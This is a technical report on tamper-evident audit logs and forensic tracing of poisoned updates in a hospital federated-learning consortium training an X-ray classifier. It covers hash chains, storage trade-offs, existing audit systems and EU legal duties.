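$$H_t = \text{hash}(H_{t-1},\ \text{record}_t)$$

It works as follows:

1. The hospitals agree on a fixed starting value $H_0$.
2. The server joins each new record to the previous hash, calculates the hash of the two together and stores it with the record.
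3. To check the log, anybody can start from $H_0$, recalculate every hash and compare the results with the stored ones.

The effect shows up in a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is $H_0 = 1$, and each record is hospital 12's loss-chart sum multiplied by ten. The sums in rounds 101 to 103 are 5.3, 7.4 and 10.0, so the first hash is 31 × 1 + 53 = 84. The next is 31 × 84 + 74 = 2,678, which becomes 678.

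If somebody changed the sum for round 102 from 7.4 to 4.4, the change would hide that the server merged hospital 12's update while the hospital was on watch.

| Round | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 53 | 084 | 53 | 084 |
| 102 | 74 | 678 | 44 | 648 |
| 103 | 100 | 118 | 100 | 188 |

Anyone who checks the log gets 648 for round 102, which doesn't match the stored 678. If the culprit overwrites 678 with 648, the mismatch moves to round 103, where the calculation now gives 188 instead of 118. (With only 1,000 possible values, the toy function would be easy to fool. SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$.)

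### Why others must hold the hashes

An operator who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every hash that depends on it. If the operator replaces the record with 44 and the last two hashes with 648 and 188, every calculation matches again. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so rebuilding even a long log takes little more than a short program. The chain by itself therefore protects against careless or partial edits but not against the person who runs the server.

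The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else. The operator could sign it and send it to all twenty hospitals with each new model. If hospital 3 has a signed hash of 118 for round 103 and the log now contains 188, the operator has changed the log. Without the signature, the operator could claim that hospital 3 made the number up. If a hash goes out every hour, the operator can secretly rewrite only the records added since the last one.

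The hospitals should also compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for hospital 12 and one for everybody else, and each would pass its own check. Ojewale and colleagues mention other arrangements, such as an outside timestamping service or a ledger run by a neutral party.

Outside copies also make it possible to detect deletions from the end of the log. Deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain in which every hash is still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this works only if the checker knows what the latest hash should be.

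A chain does not check whether a record is true, so if the server writes a false cosine in round 103, the chain preserves it. Hospitals can catch some false entries themselves by hashing the update they sent and comparing the result with the log soon after the round.

### Storing full updates or only their hashes

For a model with 25 million parameters at four bytes each, one update takes up 100 megabytes. Twenty hospitals send 480 updates a day:

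| What the server keeps | Per day | In 182 days | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 48 GB | 8.7 TB | Recalculating signals, testing old updates, tracing an attack |
| The shared model after each round | 2.4 GB | 437 GB | Returning to an earlier model |
| A 32-byte hash of each update | 15 KB | 2.8 MB | Proving which update a hospital sent |

An update can't be recovered from its hash, so if the operator develops a better detector in six months, it will need the stored updates to run it on. A hash is useful only if somebody still has the file, in which case it can prove that the file is the one the hospital sent in round 102 and not a cleaned-up version.

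The disk space for full updates is affordable. The stronger objection to keeping them is that somebody could steal them. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) warns that updates can leak, among other things, whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

Google's 2019 system for phones avoided this risk by keeping no log of individual updates, so, as Bonawitz and colleagues point out, an attacker inside the data centre cannot steal them from a log. The system stores the combined model and summary metrics, labelled with the task and round number. Its server accepts a training task only if the task comes from auditable, peer-reviewed code and passes its tests in simulation. Google's 2026 system also publishes its access policies in a transparency log.

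That choice suits phones, because the operator can't follow up on individual phones, but it suits the twenty hospitals less well, because investigating hospital 12 requires its updates. A reasonable compromise is to keep all hashes permanently and encrypted full updates for 30 days, which takes 1.4 terabytes, and to keep updates longer only for a hospital with an open case. The key could be split so that the operator can't decrypt anything without help from two of the hospitals.

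Alternatively, each hospital could store its own updates, at 2.4 gigabytes a day, while the server keeps the hashes. During an investigation, hospital 12 would hand over its files and the reviewers would check them against the log. This leaves no central archive to steal, but somebody who controls hospital 12's computers could delete the files. The loss would be suspicious, but the reviewers couldn't test the deleted updates.

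### Systems with audit functions

*Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes a system that records who was allowed to do what. Before training, each organisation issues its members signed tokens that list their permitted operations, such as fetching the model or submitting an update. Members also sign every request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. A gateway checks the token and signature, then records the operation, the decision, a reason code, the time, and hashes of the token and the request.

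In a test with the Flower framework and handwritten digits, the gateway accepted valid requests and refused both an operation that the token didn't list and requests with a wrong or outdated signature. A full check took a median of 0.261 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, not counting the time to write the log to disk. That delay is negligible for hospitals that run a training round every hour.

These tests cover only permissions. An attacker who edits hospital 12's labels doesn't change its credentials, so the gateway would accept the poisoned update and correctly log that hospital 12 sent it. The decision log also isn't tamper-evident, although Fenoglio and Treleaven say that a stronger log could replace it without other changes.

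AuditFL, the system by Balla and Lalis, puts the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. Clients reserve a place in the round with a deposit, store their updates elsewhere and publish only the hashes on the ledger. A coordinator still does the averaging, then publishes the hash of the new model. An auditor can replay a round:

1. Read the rules, the hash of the previous model and the list of published updates from the ledger.
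2. Fetch each update that the coordinator included and check it against its hash.
3. Run the same averaging program on these updates.
4. Compare the hash of the result with the published hash of the new model.

The averaging has to be exactly reproducible. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same updates in a different order can change the last digits of the result, which changes its hash. If the log omits the order or the weights, a legitimate training round could look fraudulent.

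Balla and Lalis ran the system with up to 200 clients for 12 rounds on handwritten digits. The largest run needed 5,026 transactions and stored 144.9 mebibytes of models and updates, whose hashes took up 0.163 mebibytes. Accuracy was the same as without the ledger. In separate simulations with 50 clients, every round still finished when up to half of the updates were missing or invalid, and final accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

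The runs with up to 200 clients used a local test chain, and the failure simulations used no blockchain, so the delays of a public network remain unknown. The replay checks only that the coordinator averaged the published updates correctly, so rounds 100 to 102 would pass despite hospital 12's poisoned updates. The auditor also needs every full update, which brings back the privacy problem. Twenty hospitals that know each other can probably get most of the benefit from signed hashes, without a blockchain or deposits.

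Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library for their audit trail. It attaches to a common training program, writes records to a file with a SHA-256 chain, and includes a checker that reports the first mismatch. Staff can enter approvals and waivers from the command line. An organisation can also keep a sensitive record in-house and publish a signed pointer to it. Hospital 12 could do this with its database log, so that the other hospitals know the log exists and hasn't changed without seeing its contents. The paper describes the library's overhead as modest but gives no measurements.

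The two frameworks this report mentions most often have simpler logging functions. According to NVFLARE's *Auditing*, the server and every client log user commands and training events in their own text files. An entry can refer to the matching event on the other side, such as when a client receives a task from the server. This gives some protection against tampering, because if an operator deletes a line from the server's log, a hospital's log may still point to the missing entry.

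The code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.fuel.sec.audit* (2021) adds plain lines to a file without a hash chain or signatures. It records the computer's local time without a time zone, so an investigator comparing logs from several countries has to work out the time differences.

Flower's *Configure Audit Logging* describes a feature of the paid Enterprise version. The feature records the time in UTC, the account or client, its network address, the action, the training run, a hash of the application and whether the action succeeded.

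| System | Main content | Hashes of updates | Signals and thresholds | Reveals later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session admission gateway | Accepted and refused requests | Hash of each request | No | No |
| AuditFL | Submissions, merges and payments | Yes | Contribution scores only | Yes |
| Audit trail for language models | Training, deployment and approvals | Hashes of models | If the operator adds them | Yes, if others hold the hashes |
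| NVIDIA FLARE | Commands and training events | No | No | No |
| Flower Enterprise | Requests from users and clients | No | No | Not described |

None of these would by itself produce the entry for hospital 12's quarantine. The operator would have to write the signals, thresholds and reasons into the log. They could use the framework's events to confirm who connected and when.

Some platforms already collect some of the background information for an audit. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García et al., 2025) describes a research platform that runs both Flower and FLARE servers and monitors how far each client's model diverges from the others. The operator can revoke a suspicious client's access token immediately. The platform also assembles a provenance graph for models developed on it, linking each model to the code, software build and training run that produced it. The graph uses information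 that existing tools generate, so developers don't have to change those tools, but it lacks any detail the tools leave out.

### Tracing a fault or an attacker afterwards

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is a wrong answer from the finished model. For example, a doctor may notice that the model classified an obvious case of pneumonia as healthy. The operator then has to find out which hospital's updates caused the error.

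*FedDebug* (2023) adapts debugging tools to federated training. An engineer can set a breakpoint in the training, fix the problem and replay from there. To find the faulty client, it uses differential testing, giving several models the same inputs and looking for the one that behaves differently. It reportedly identified a faulty client with 100% accuracy in 2.1% of the time a training round takes. This result is for faults that hold back training, which a backdoor may not do.

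*TraceFL* (2023) starts from a single prediction. It finds the neurons that influenced the prediction most, then calculates how much each client contributed to those neurons. This is possible because federated averaging is a weighted sum. If a neuron receives the inputs $a$ and client $k$'s version of it has the weights $v^k$, the signal in the shared model splits exactly into one part per client (leaving out the bias):

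$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(v^k \cdot a\bigr)$$

Adding up each client's parts over the important neurons ranks the clients, but the ranking includes only clients whose models went into that version of the global model. By round 118, hospital 12 has been in quarantine for 15 rounds, so it wouldn't appear in the ranking even if its backdoor were still in the model. The operator would have to examine the versions from rounds 100 to 102, which requires the hospitals' updates from those rounds.

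Jia, Fang and Liu (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed FLForensics for cases in which the defences during training have failed. It starts with an input that the model misclassifies because of the attack. They prove that it can separate malicious from honest clients under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. The method can't discover a hidden backdoor, because somebody has to find the misclassified input first.

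The basic idea of tracing over many rounds is easy to show. Let $x$ be the misclassified X-ray and $y$ its correct label. To a first approximation, client $k$'s updates changed the loss on this image by

$$s_k = \sum_t \frac{n_k}{n}\,\nabla \ell(w_t; x, y) \cdot \Delta_k^t$$

A positive score means that the client's updates made the correct answer less likely. If the five updates from the invented example have equal weights and the gradient for the X-ray is (−1.0, −0.2), only hospital 12 made the model worse on this image. Its score for one round is +0.15, while hospitals A, B, C and 7 score −0.20, −0.18, −0.22 and −0.16.

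One image is not enough evidence to accuse anyone. Updates from hospital 3, the children's hospital, might raise the loss on an adult's X-ray for innocent reasons, so the operator should compare the scores with those for similar images that the model classifies correctly. The operator also needs the shared model and the full updates from every round in question to calculate the scores. If the server kept only hashes, this is impossible unless the hospitals still have the files.

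### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has rules on logs and poisoning for high-risk AI systems, which would probably include a diagnostic pneumonia classifier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations may keep personal data. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives voluntary advice.

| Provision | To whom it applies | What it requires or advises |
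|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers, who develop a high-risk system or have it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
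| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, who use a high-risk system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control, again for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | Keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires |
| UK code | Mainly operators of AI systems | Log actions, and analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of drift or poisoning |

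The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

According to Ojewale and colleagues, Article 12 is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. The article mainly covers logs from a system in use, so it may not cover a record of every training round. Such a record would still help a provider show how it detects poisoning under Article 15. None of the four articles requires anyone to keep copies of individual updates.

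In a consortium, it may be unclear who the provider is. The hospitals might develop the classifier jointly and then each use it on patients, which could make them providers as well as deployers. They should settle in their contract who keeps which logs.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the hospitals have to choose one and be able to justify it. Staff names in the log are certainly personal data, and stored updates may be too if somebody could use them to learn about identifiable patients. Deleting a name from a hash chain would break the chain, so it should contain only a random code for each person, with the names in a separate file that the hospitals can delete when the retention period ends.
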